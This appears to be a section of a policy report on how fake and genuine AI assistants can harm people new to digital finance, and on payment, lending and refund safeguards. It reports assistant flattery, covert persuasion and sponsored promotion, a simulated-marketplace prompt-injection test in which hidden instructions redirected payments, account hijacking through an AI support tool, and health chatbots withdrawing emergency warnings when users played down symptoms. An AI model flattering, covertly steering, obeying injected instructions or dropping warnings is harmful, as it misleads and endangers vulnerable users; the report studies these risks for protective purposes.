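Fake AI apps appeared within months of ChatGPT's release. In May 2023, Meta announced that since March it had found about ten families of malicious software posing as ChatGPT or similar tools. That same month, the security company Sophos described other apps that charged people for a chatbot OpenAI offered for free. Neither company reported how many victims were new to the internet, and nobody appears to have counted them since.

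A novice user has fewer ways to recognise a fake assistant than a fake banking app. A fake banking app has to show the customer her balance, and she may notice that it is wrong. A fake assistant only has to hold a conversation, so it could give good answers while overcharging her or copying her contact list, as the abusive loan apps did. Those good answers would give her a reason to trust it.

Messaging apps and phone lines make assistants accessible, but also easy to imitate. In a messaging app, an assistant is another contact with a name and a picture, and on a phone line it is only a number and a voice. Real giveaways, like those by Airtel and Jio in India, can make a scam caller's offer to "activate" a free assistant sound plausible.

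The closest figures on apps that pose as AI assistants come from the 2025 consumer surveys discussed earlier, in which a third or more of the people who lost money to fraud lost it through fraudulent financial apps. The surveys didn't count fake assistants separately, and there may have been very few of them. People who have just bought a smartphone and do not yet know which apps to trust may be at greatest risk, but no evidence shows this.

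### When a real assistant flatters or persuades

A genuine assistant can also steer its user, most simply through flattery: it agrees with people and praises their ideas because they like to hear it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too eager to please. A shopkeeper who plans to borrow money for a second stall needs to hear about the repayments. If the assistant calls her plan brilliant instead, it fails her even if it says nothing false. Other people could correct this, but some users consult the assistant because they have nobody else to ask.

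Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had 6,923 people chat by text with either an AI or a human persuader. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a chat about something else, ordinary people moved these ratings by about 5 points, elite competitive debaters by about 8, and AI by about 13. The debaters had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000.

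The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. It replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it persuaded people no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader made inaccurate claims.

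Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, and a phone assistant has to be much briefer. A caller would therefore hear something closer to the restricted AI, which could still do harm because it was as persuasive as a well-trained debater. On a screen, a slow reader might give up on a long reply or be impressed by its length.

In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The money was a bonus, not part of anyone's savings. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, any increase in giving among those who had talked to the AI was small enough to be explained by chance. The effect on opinions also shrank, from about 13 points to 2 within five to ten months. However, a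 short-lived effect can still be enough to get someone to sign up for a loan, because she has to be convinced only once.

### Hidden persuasion in ordinary use

Hidden instructions to persuade the user are a more relevant danger than open persuasion, which most assistants don't attempt. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. A second group used an unmodified chatbot for the same period and then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly.

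Eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, which was too little to distinguish from zero, while one open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the effect of hidden persuasion was detectable but about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely brought up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage one. Another reason is that the remarks were short, and a passing comment is less convincing than a sustained argument. Even among people who saw the chatbot's argument, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of an open conversation.

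An earlier test of the same chatbot found a larger hidden effect. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly instructed it either to defend social media or to give a balanced view. The table compares the results in standard deviations, which makes different questionnaires roughly comparable.

| Experiment by Velez and colleagues | How the subject came up | Persuasion | Effect |
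|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income, eight weeks | The chatbot waited for an opening | Hidden | 0.03 |
| Social media | Participants discussed it as a paid task | Hidden | 0.17 |
| Basic income, one conversation | The survey set the subject | Open | 0.36 |

The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but it suggests that hidden persuasion works better when the user is already discussing the subject. Shopping is an extreme case, because the user has come for a recommendation. In the book experiment described earlier, Salvi and colleagues also tested a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books without being noticed. Of its users, 40.7 percent chose a sponsored book, nearly twice the share among search engine users, and only about 15 percent noticed any bias. The chatbot was less effective when it promoted the books covertly than when it did so without restraint.

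The one-point result is therefore reassuring about quiet political influence, but much less so about loans. When a farmer asks where she can borrow, an assistant with a hidden sponsor can promote that sponsor's loans without having to raise the subject. About 4.5 percent of conversations on Velez's chatbot concerned everyday money or work, and a person who is short of cash probably asks about money more often than that.

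Companies that try this risk losing customers. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who received the hidden arguments were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. When the book buyers learned which books were sponsored, the share who preferred their book to a $1 payment fell by about 5 percentage points in each group whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, but most of those who had wanted the book still kept it. A user whose telecom company chose her assistant may have no other to switch to.

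Neither the British nor the American persuasion experiment was designed to test less educated users. Hackenburg's participants were fluent in English and took part in online surveys. Velez's averaged about 5 on a seven-point education scale. All of them could hold long conversations by text. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the British policy being discussed and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This is the closest available result about novices, but people who know little about a policy may still be well educated. The figures also compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show that less informed people changed their minds more.

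It is unknown whether novice users are easier to steer. They may know less about loans or insurance, and so be less able to resist an argument about them. But the fluent readers in these experiments could barely recognise false claims and mostly overlooked hidden promotion, so novices may not do much worse.

### Assistants that can pay

An assistant that acts for the user makes at least part of the decision to pay, whereas the Kenyan farm services described earlier give advice and leave any payment to the farmer. In India, people use a system called UPI to move money between bank accounts by phone. The organisation that runs UPI introduced spoken payments in Hindi and English in 2023. In October 2025, it began a pilot with OpenAI and the payments company Razorpay that lets customers buy goods within ChatGPT. The first people to shop this way are unlikely to be novices, but spoken payments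 appeal most to people who find menus difficult.

The simplest failure is a misheard instruction. If a system recognised each spoken digit correctly 99.5 percent of the time, it would get a whole ten-digit phone number right about 95 percent of the time. Some of the wrong numbers would belong to strangers. People also mistype numbers, and 80 percent of Kenyan mobile money users have sent money to a wrong one at least once. An assistant that confirmed the recipient's name before paying might well make fewer mistakes than its user.

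Deception is harder to compare with anything users did before. To compare prices or read a bill, an assistant has to read text written by strangers, some of which may contain instructions meant for the assistant. In a simulated marketplace that Microsoft researchers built in 2025, such instructions led some models, including GPT-4o, to send every payment to a dishonest seller. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the attacks. The buyers and sellers were all AI models and no real money changed hands, so the test shows that the weakness exists and varies between models, but not how often customers would lose money.

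Attackers can also exploit a company's own assistant. In June 2026, attackers hijacked Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support. This kind of attack can succeed without the account's owner clicking on anything, giving away a password or ever using the assistant, so training owners to recognise scams would not prevent it.

In these cases, novices may be no more likely than others to be affected, because the trick works on the software rather than the person, but they could lose more. A trader who sells through a single Instagram account loses her customers until she gets the account back. Someone who struggles with forms and passwords will probably take longer to do that, much as less educated fraud victims in Uganda recovered money less often. Failures of assistants that act for users will therefore probably harm novices more, though nobody has shown this. For a woman who cannot read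 her payment messages, the hardest part may be noticing the failure. If she asks the same assistant what it paid and to whom, she is relying on the system that made the mistake to report it.

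## Safeguards built into payments, lending and assistants

A woman who cannot read her payment messages needs protection that works even when she doesn't notice a problem. Phone companies, lenders, regulators and developers can build it into services, for example by delaying risky payments, refunding victims or stopping an assistant from withdrawing a medical warning. The table ranks such safeguards by strength of evidence.

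| Safeguard | Best evidence | Outcome measured | Novice users in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| More mobile money agents | Randomised trial, Ghana | Overcharging | Many customers new to formal finance |
| Information for agents and customers | Field experiment, Ghana | Overcharging | Probably similar customers |
| Slower loan payout | Natural experiment, Mexico | Repayment | Poor borrowers, all online with bank accounts |
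| Payee name checks | Before-and-after figures, UK and Netherlands | Wrong payments and fraud | No separate results |
| Waiting period after a change of device | Before-and-after figures, Malaysia | Fraud | No separate results |
| Refund rules | Before-and-after figures, UK | Share of losses refunded | No separate results |
| Lending and app store rules | One survey, no earlier figure | Harassment | No separate results |
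| Automatic scam warnings | Counts of warnings | None | None |
| Tests with simulated users | Faults found in three services | None in patients | None, only simulated ones |
| Payment read-back, human handover, vetted sources | Plausible only | None | None |

A natural experiment compares people whom chance, rather than a researcher, has treated differently.

### More agents and less overcharging

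In rural Ghana, mobile money agents overcharged on more than 30 percent of transactions, and half of customers distrusted them. The largest provider, MTN, had stopped appointing new agents. For *Randomized Entry* (Annan, 2025), the researcher persuaded MTN and a state-linked bank's wallet service to admit some new agents at random. The trial covered 136 low-income localities, each with about 5,000 people and four or five agents. A third of the localities got one new agent, a third got three, and the rest got none. The 170 new agents were local shopkeepers who added mobile money to their existing businesses.

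The researchers then audited agents' charges against the official tariff. The headline result was that overcharging fell by half. Established agents near the new ones overcharged 35 percent less often than agents in the comparison localities. New agents overcharged 28 percent less often than those established agents, or about 53 percent less often than the comparison agents. A customer who stayed with her usual agent therefore benefited too, but by less than the headline result suggests.

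This is the best evidence of a safeguard working for people similar to novice users. Annan describes the customers as poor, financially unsophisticated and new to formal financial transactions, though the headline results do not show separate figures for those who read with difficulty. Customers needed no training. IPA's *Increasing Mobile Money Competition Improves Services* reports that their satisfaction rose by 9 percent.

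Information can work in a similar way if it reaches both agents and customers. *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information* (Annan, 2025) reports another field experiment in Ghana, in which a programme aimed at both groups cut misconduct by 21 percentage points, or 72 percent. That implies a fall from about 29 to 8 percent. Part of the effect came from customers' more accurate beliefs, so the programme was partly training. The rest came from agents' concern for their reputation, which can protect even customers who never learned the right price.

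Both experiments relied on comparing the actual charge with an official price. An assistant's advice has no official price to compare it with, but a regulator could use many accounts to ask the same question about loans and record which lenders the assistant recommends. More competition among assistants might help less than more agents did in Ghana, because users may find bad advice harder to recognise than an extra fee.

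### Slower loans

The delays that led to fewer defaults at the Mexican lender came from its normal processing rather than a planned test. Staff sent approved loans to the bank in batches, two to four times a day, and anyone who applied slightly too late for one batch had to wait for the next. In *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, Burlando, Kuhn and Prina (2023) compared borrowers on either side of these cut-offs. Nobody knew in advance when a batch would go out, so the two groups should have been alike.

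Borrowers who missed a batch waited 9.8 hours longer on average. Across 11,512 loans, mostly worth $75 to $150, missing a batch raised the share repaid by 5.6 percentage points. Normally, about 27 percent of loans went unpaid. The researchers had to reconstruct the cut-offs from the lender's records, and they left out loans requested within 20 minutes after each cut-off. Changing that window barely altered the result.

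For people borrowing from this lender for the first time, repayment rose by a similar 5.4 points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. These borrowers were not necessarily novice users, since all had applied through a web browser and had a bank account, although their median reported income was about $52 a month.

The delay's effect came mainly from married borrowers whose money arrived the next day. Burlando and colleagues suspect that these borrowers reconsidered how to spend the loan or discussed it with their spouse, but they cannot confirm this with their data. Cancellations do not explain the effect, because borrowers could hardly cancel a loan once it was in the queue.

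Borrowers who repay more reliably are also not necessarily better off, since someone can repay a loan by eating less. The researchers call the effect on borrowers' welfare ambiguous. The lender gained, because more loans were repaid and borrowers seemed no less likely to borrow again. It still advertised loans "in minutes", perhaps because it feared that admitting to a delay would drive customers to faster lenders. A regulator could remove that fear by requiring every lender to impose the same wait. But the delay in Mexico surprised borrowers, and people who expect a wait might plan their spending around it.

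Delaying loans can also harm borrowers in an emergency. Blackmon and colleagues found that 18 percent of mobile borrowers in Kenya had used their latest loan for emergency expenses. A ten-hour wait could stop some of them from paying a clinic that night. A lender could make an exception for emergencies, but other borrowers would soon learn to claim an emergency too.

### Pauses and name checks before a payment

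*Solutions to Protect Consumers from Fraud in Digital Finance* (Chang, Duflos and Chalwe-Mulenga, 2026) lists 56 anti-fraud measures that show some sign of success. Several are frictions, which are deliberate pauses, checks or limits placed before a risky action.

| Friction | Reported result |
|---|---|
| UK: bank compares the payee's name with the account holder's | Claims for misdirected payments fell 53% |
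| Netherlands: the same check at Rabobank | Misdirected payments fell 50% and invoice fraud 70% within nine months |
| Malaysia: 12-hour wait after registering a new device or raising a limit | Unauthorised fraud using malware or phishing fell 52% in 2024 |
| Singapore: savings that the customer can release only in person | 370,000 users had locked S$30 billion by mid-2025 |

None of these figures has a comparison group. Malaysia introduced its waiting period alongside a limit of one device per customer and a switch to freeze accounts, so nobody can separate its effect from theirs. Singapore's figure measures uptake, not losses avoided. It averages about S$81,000 per user, which suggests that the lock mainly protects people with substantial savings.

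Name checks are probably better at preventing mistakes than deception. In the false reversal scam, the victim already knows she is paying a stranger, so an unfamiliar name may not alarm her. India requires users of its UPI payment system to confirm the recipient's name before they enter their PIN. Unless the phone speaks the name aloud, the check is of little use to someone who cannot read it. Chang and colleagues also warn that nicknames, joint accounts and trading names set off false alerts, which people learn to ignore.

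India has considered going further. Its central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), counted 2.8 million reports of digital payment fraud in 2025, involving about 229 billion rupees. In April 2026, RBI's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* proposed a one-hour delay on transfers of 10,000 rupees or more to individuals and small firms. The payer could cancel during that hour. Payments to merchants and to payees the payer had marked as safe would be exempt. RBI acknowledged that a fraudster could persuade a victim to mark him as safe.

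Transfers above the threshold accounted for 98.5 percent of reported losses but only 45 percent of cases. If these shares held in 2025, the other 1.5 million or so victims lost an average of about 2,200 rupees (roughly $25), which is close to the median losses in the five-country fraud surveys. The delay would therefore have missed most of the frauds that poor users are likely to suffer, but delaying every small transfer would disrupt far more legitimate payments.

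By November, the central bank had dropped the compulsory delay, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). The new draft would give customers a "Stop Switch" that blocks further outgoing payments. Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly* (2026) reports that customers could also name a trusted person, who would have one hour to approve transfers above a limit the customer sets. The rules would take effect in July 2027.

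The revised plan avoids delaying everyone, but it depends more on the user's skill. A customer has to know the switch exists and realise she needs it, and she has to sign up for trusted-person approval before a fraudster calls. People new to digital payments seem the least likely to do either.

### Why Kenyans still pay the wrong number

An extra verification step does not guarantee that money goes to the right number. In the 2025 survey in Kenya by Blackmon and colleagues, 89 percent of respondents said they had to complete such a step before sending money to a new number, but 80 percent had at some time sent money to a wrong number.

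These figures do not prove that the check fails. The 80 percent figure counts mistakes made at any point in a person's life, including years when the check may not have existed, and some wrong numbers may belong to people the sender had paid before. In 2021, 35 percent of users had made the mistake within the previous year, but the 2025 report gives no matching figure. The comparison does show that an extra step is not enough to make such mistakes rare, since a person in a hurry can easily approve a wrong name.

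The report gives conflicting figures for the share of people who could not recover their money. The summary gives 68 percent, which is consistent with a page heading stating that most could not, but the text under that heading gives 32 percent. The two figures add up to 100, so one of them is probably the share who did recover their money.

Another survey result gives some support to the lower figure. Only 10 percent of respondents had lost money in the past year for reasons other than fraud, unexpected fees or overcharging, mostly by paying a wrong number. If about 35 percent still made that mistake each year, as in 2021, fewer than three in ten of them lost the money. But the mistake may have become less common, and respondents may have understood "lost" in different ways. Tabulating the individual answers could settle the question, which the published figures cannot.

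### Rules for lenders and app stores

Kenya has required digital lenders to obtain a licence from its central bank since 2022. The regulations forbid lenders to threaten borrowers, shame them in public or contact people in their phone book about a debt. In the same year, India's central bank issued rules that make lenders state the full annual cost of a loan and let borrowers return it without penalty during a short cooling-off period. Indian loan apps also may not read a borrower's contacts or call records. Nigeria's consumer protection commission began registering loan apps in 2022 and issued fuller regulations in 2025. Since May 2023, Google has barred personal loan apps in its Play store from reading contacts and photos.

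A ban on loan apps reading contacts should be easier to enforce than a ban on harassment. Google can check which permissions an app requests before anybody installs it, but a regulator usually learns of a threatening call only if the borrower complains. Google's rule also protects people who would have agreed to share their contacts without understanding the request.

However, apps installed from a link never pass through the store. In *Protecting vulnerable audiences is at the heart of AI Safety efforts* (Kotsovinos, 2025), a Google executive reports that the company's software had blocked more than 115 million attempts in India to install outside apps requesting permissions that fraudsters often abuse. The figure counts attempts, not people, and covers more than loan apps, but it suggests that many people try to install risky apps from outside the store.

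Google also worked with India's central bank to publish a list of authorised lending apps. Few novice users will look up such a list, but an assistant could check it for them whenever they name a lender.

A third of borrowers in the 2025 Kenyan survey reported harassment three years after the rules began, so the rules have not ended it. Nobody knows whether they have reduced it, because the survey has no earlier figure for comparison and does not separate licensed lenders from others. Repeating the question in the next survey would at least show the trend.

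### Getting lost money back

Redress means handling complaints and recovering lost money. Among Kenyans who had lost money to fraud, an unexpected fee or a service fault in the past year, 43 percent sought redress. Among people who sought redress over lost money, 41 percent recovered some or all of it. If both rates apply to the same people, about 18 in 100 who lost money got any back by complaining.

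Complaining can also cost money. Blackmon and colleagues report that 36 percent of those who sought redress spent money doing so, for example on airtime or bus fares. They spent $3.09 on average, about a sixth of the median fraud loss of $19. Customer care has also become harder to reach. A quarter of respondents had struggled to reach it within the past year, whereas in 2021 only 17 percent had ever had this problem. Rural customers recovered money more often than urban ones.

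The UK has moved much of the loss from payment scams from customers to payment companies. Since October 2024, people tricked into paying a fraudster can claim up to £85,000, normally paid within five business days and split equally between the companies that sent and received the money. Chang and colleagues report that in the first year victims got back 88 percent of the money lost to scams that the rule covers. The share was 65 percent in 2023 under an earlier voluntary code, but the comparison is rough because that code covered 10 companies and the new rule covers 60.

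Companies rejected 3 percent of claims on the grounds that the customer had been grossly negligent. The gross negligence standard matters for novice users because a looser one would let a company blame customers for ignoring warnings they could not read.

A refund rule can greatly reduce losses, but only for people who claim. The hypothetical novice user loses $1.20 per question to wrong answers before any recovery, and $0.90 after recovering a quarter of it. If she recovered 88 percent, her expected loss would fall to about $0.14, less than the experienced user's $0.20. But if she claimed only 43 percent of the time, as Kenyans do, she would still lose about $0.75. Companies could close most of the gap between $0.75 and $0.14 by refunding customers automatically when company records show the fraud.

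A small mobile money company may be unable to afford such refunds, or may protect itself by turning away customers who look risky. People might also make false claims, although Chang and colleagues see no evidence of this in the UK so far. Singapore divides some scam losses between banks and phone companies according to which failed in its duties, giving both a reason to prevent fraud.

India's November draft is narrower. It would make banks responsible for losses caused by their own negligence, according to a 2026 report by the Hindi news site Jagran. The Business Standard editorial *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) argues that giving customers more control should not relieve banks of their duty to prevent fraud and compensate victims.

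Assistants that act on a user's behalf will make liability harder to assign. If a hidden instruction on a web page causes an assistant to pay a thief, the customer has not been careless, but the payment may look properly authorised to her bank. Unless a rule specifies which company must refund her, the bank and the assistant's provider can each send her to the other.

### Scam warnings and their false alarms

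Google's scam detection analyses phone calls from unknown numbers and flags those that sound like a scam. It runs on the phone, so the conversation does not leave the device. But the feature is available only on Pixel phones and is off by default, so few novice users in India are likely to benefit from it. A pilot with three Indian payment apps may reach more of them, because it works on most recent Android phones. If someone opens one of the apps while sharing her screen with an unknown caller, a warning appears with a single button that ends both the call and the sharing.

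Kotsovinos reports that Google Pay shows more than a million fraud warnings a week, but not how many were correct or how many people stopped the payment after seeing one. The number of warnings would also rise if the system mistook more honest payments for fraud.

False alarms are a particular problem when fraud is rare. Suppose a system catches 90 percent of frauds and wrongly flags 4 percent of honest transactions. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, it will issue about 409 warnings per 10,000 payments, and only 9 of them will be right. Customers would soon learn to dismiss them. If people instead asked an equally accurate assistant about messages they already found suspicious, and one in ten of those was a scam, about 71 percent of its warnings would be right. Warnings from a tool that people consult when they are suspicious can therefore be more credible than warnings from one that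 checks every payment, but such a tool doesn't help people who fail to suspect a scam.

Few companies publish figures for both hits and false alarms. Chang and colleagues cite a Spanish system that pools data from more than 70 banks. Reportedly, 52 percent of its new alerts turned out to be fraud and another 20 percent provided useful information, so about 28 percent were presumably false alarms. Systems of this kind look for departures from a customer's normal behaviour, so they may misjudge new customers, who have no established pattern yet.

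Tan, See and Kok (2025), in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, tested a more elaborate aid for people who receive suspicious messages. A language model trained to imitate scammers predicts the other person's next message, and only the user sees the prediction. If the real reply closely resembles it, the user has reason to worry. The system also displays a score for how likely the conversation is to be a scam.

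The tool helped people detect scams, especially fake job offers, but those most at risk were often the least willing to accept its help. It is also demanding to use, because the user has to read and compare two sets of messages. Someone who reads with difficulty would need a spoken verdict and a simple instruction, such as to hang up and call the bank.

### Safeguards inside the assistant

Before sending a payment, an assistant can read the recipient's name and the amount aloud and wait for the user to agree. The UK's name checks suggest this could help, but wrong payments in Kenya suggest the benefit may be limited. The name should come from the bank or mobile money company, because an assistant that has misheard a number or followed a hidden instruction may read back the wrong details. Ideally, the company would speak the confirmation itself, so that one faulty system could not both make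 the mistake and approve it.

Restricting an assistant to vetted sources should reduce invented answers, and it suits narrow services such as farm advice. But the sources can be wrong, as the published late fee was in Malawi. Even when the sources are correct, the speech model can match a question to the wrong page, such as a question about mushrooms to the page on mosquitoes. Explanations can make correct advice more acceptable, as they seemed to in the Bangalore study of medical chatbots.

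An assistant can pass cases it cannot handle to a person, but this works only if it recognises those cases and someone answers. A service with one nurse and thousands of users may leave urgent cases waiting, and a user told that a nurse will call may stop looking for help elsewhere.

An assistant can also recognise an emergency and then reverse that assessment. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) found this in tests of three health services that run on WhatsApp. One screens people in India for a breathing programme, another supports people who care for children with hearing problems in South Africa, and the third coaches women with diabetes in Kenya. One language model played the users, a separate one judged the conversations afterwards, and the services answered as they would in real use. The tests produced more than 5,000 turns of conversation.

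The researchers tried to make the simulated users behave like the real ones. Local staff who had read earlier conversations reviewed each character. Some characters mixed Hindi and English, misspelled the names of medicines or knew their tablets only by colour and shape. Others used a Hindi expression that can mean either nausea or feeling generally unwell. The researchers also had to tell the simulated users to resist advice, because language models that play users tend to be unrealistically cooperative.

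The assistants correctly identified emergencies at first, but withdrew their warnings when the user played down the symptoms without adding any medical facts. One agreed that bleeding in pregnancy was "not a problem" because it had followed intercourse. Another agreed that a child with an ear infection, a bad headache and sensitivity to light could wait until morning. The fault appeared in general-purpose models and in one trained for medicine.

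Real patients have good reasons to play symptoms down. They may fear the diagnosis, lack the money for a clinic or be unable to miss a day's work. An assistant that drops an emergency warning under this pressure would be most dangerous to people for whom care is hardest to reach. Developers could prevent this by letting only new medical information or a human reviewer cancel the warning. This would cause some unnecessary journeys, which are also a burden for poor families.

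A small charity can afford this kind of testing because the testers need only the service's WhatsApp number. It is good at finding faults before launch, and the developers revised their services over two to four rounds. It cannot show how often real patients encounter these faults or whether the revisions improved their health. Mittal and colleagues include staff from the company that developed the method and from the services it tested, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

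### What protection costs the people it protects

Identity checks can exclude the people who need them most. In the Kenyan survey, 10 percent of respondents used a SIM card not registered in their name. If the card is registered to a relative, a name check would show the relative's name to anyone trying to pay the user, and a cautious payer might cancel. Face recognition works less well for some groups, and Chang and colleagues point out that people cannot replace their face or fingerprints if criminals steal the data. Measures that require a smartphone or a reliable connection exclude people who don't have one.

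Some safeguards also give other people information or control. A name check shows the owner's name to anyone who types in a number, and a fraudster could use that name to sound convincing. With trusted-person approval, a husband or son acting as the trusted person would learn of every large transfer a woman makes and could block it. In Kenya, 9 percent of respondents had experienced a financial disagreement with a partner or household decision-maker, which Blackmon and colleagues treat as a possible sign of financial abuse. A woman in that position may need protection from the same person her bank would ask to approve her transfers.

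The approver may also be asleep or out of reach when a relative needs money for hospital care. RBI lists this delay as a drawback, along with the legal oddity of giving someone power over an account in which they have no stake. Letting customers choose someone outside the family, and replace that person privately, would reduce the risk of abuse. However, the waiting period that protects against fraudsters making such a change would also delay a woman trying to escape her husband's control.

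### What the new AI rules require

AI rules so far offer novice users little specific protection. India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary and rely mainly on existing laws. Kenya's national AI strategy, published in March 2025, is a plan and places no duties on companies. Kenya's older data protection law is more useful because it limits fully automated decisions that have serious effects, which could include loan refusals.

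Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that pushed expensive loans on people in severe poverty might break this rule. However, the ban does not mention difficulty with reading or inexperience online, and the Act does not protect a farmer in Kenya whose assistant operates only there. Since August 2026, the Act has also required companies to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This could help callers who would otherwise mistake a synthetic voice for a person, but they still would not know whether its answers were right.
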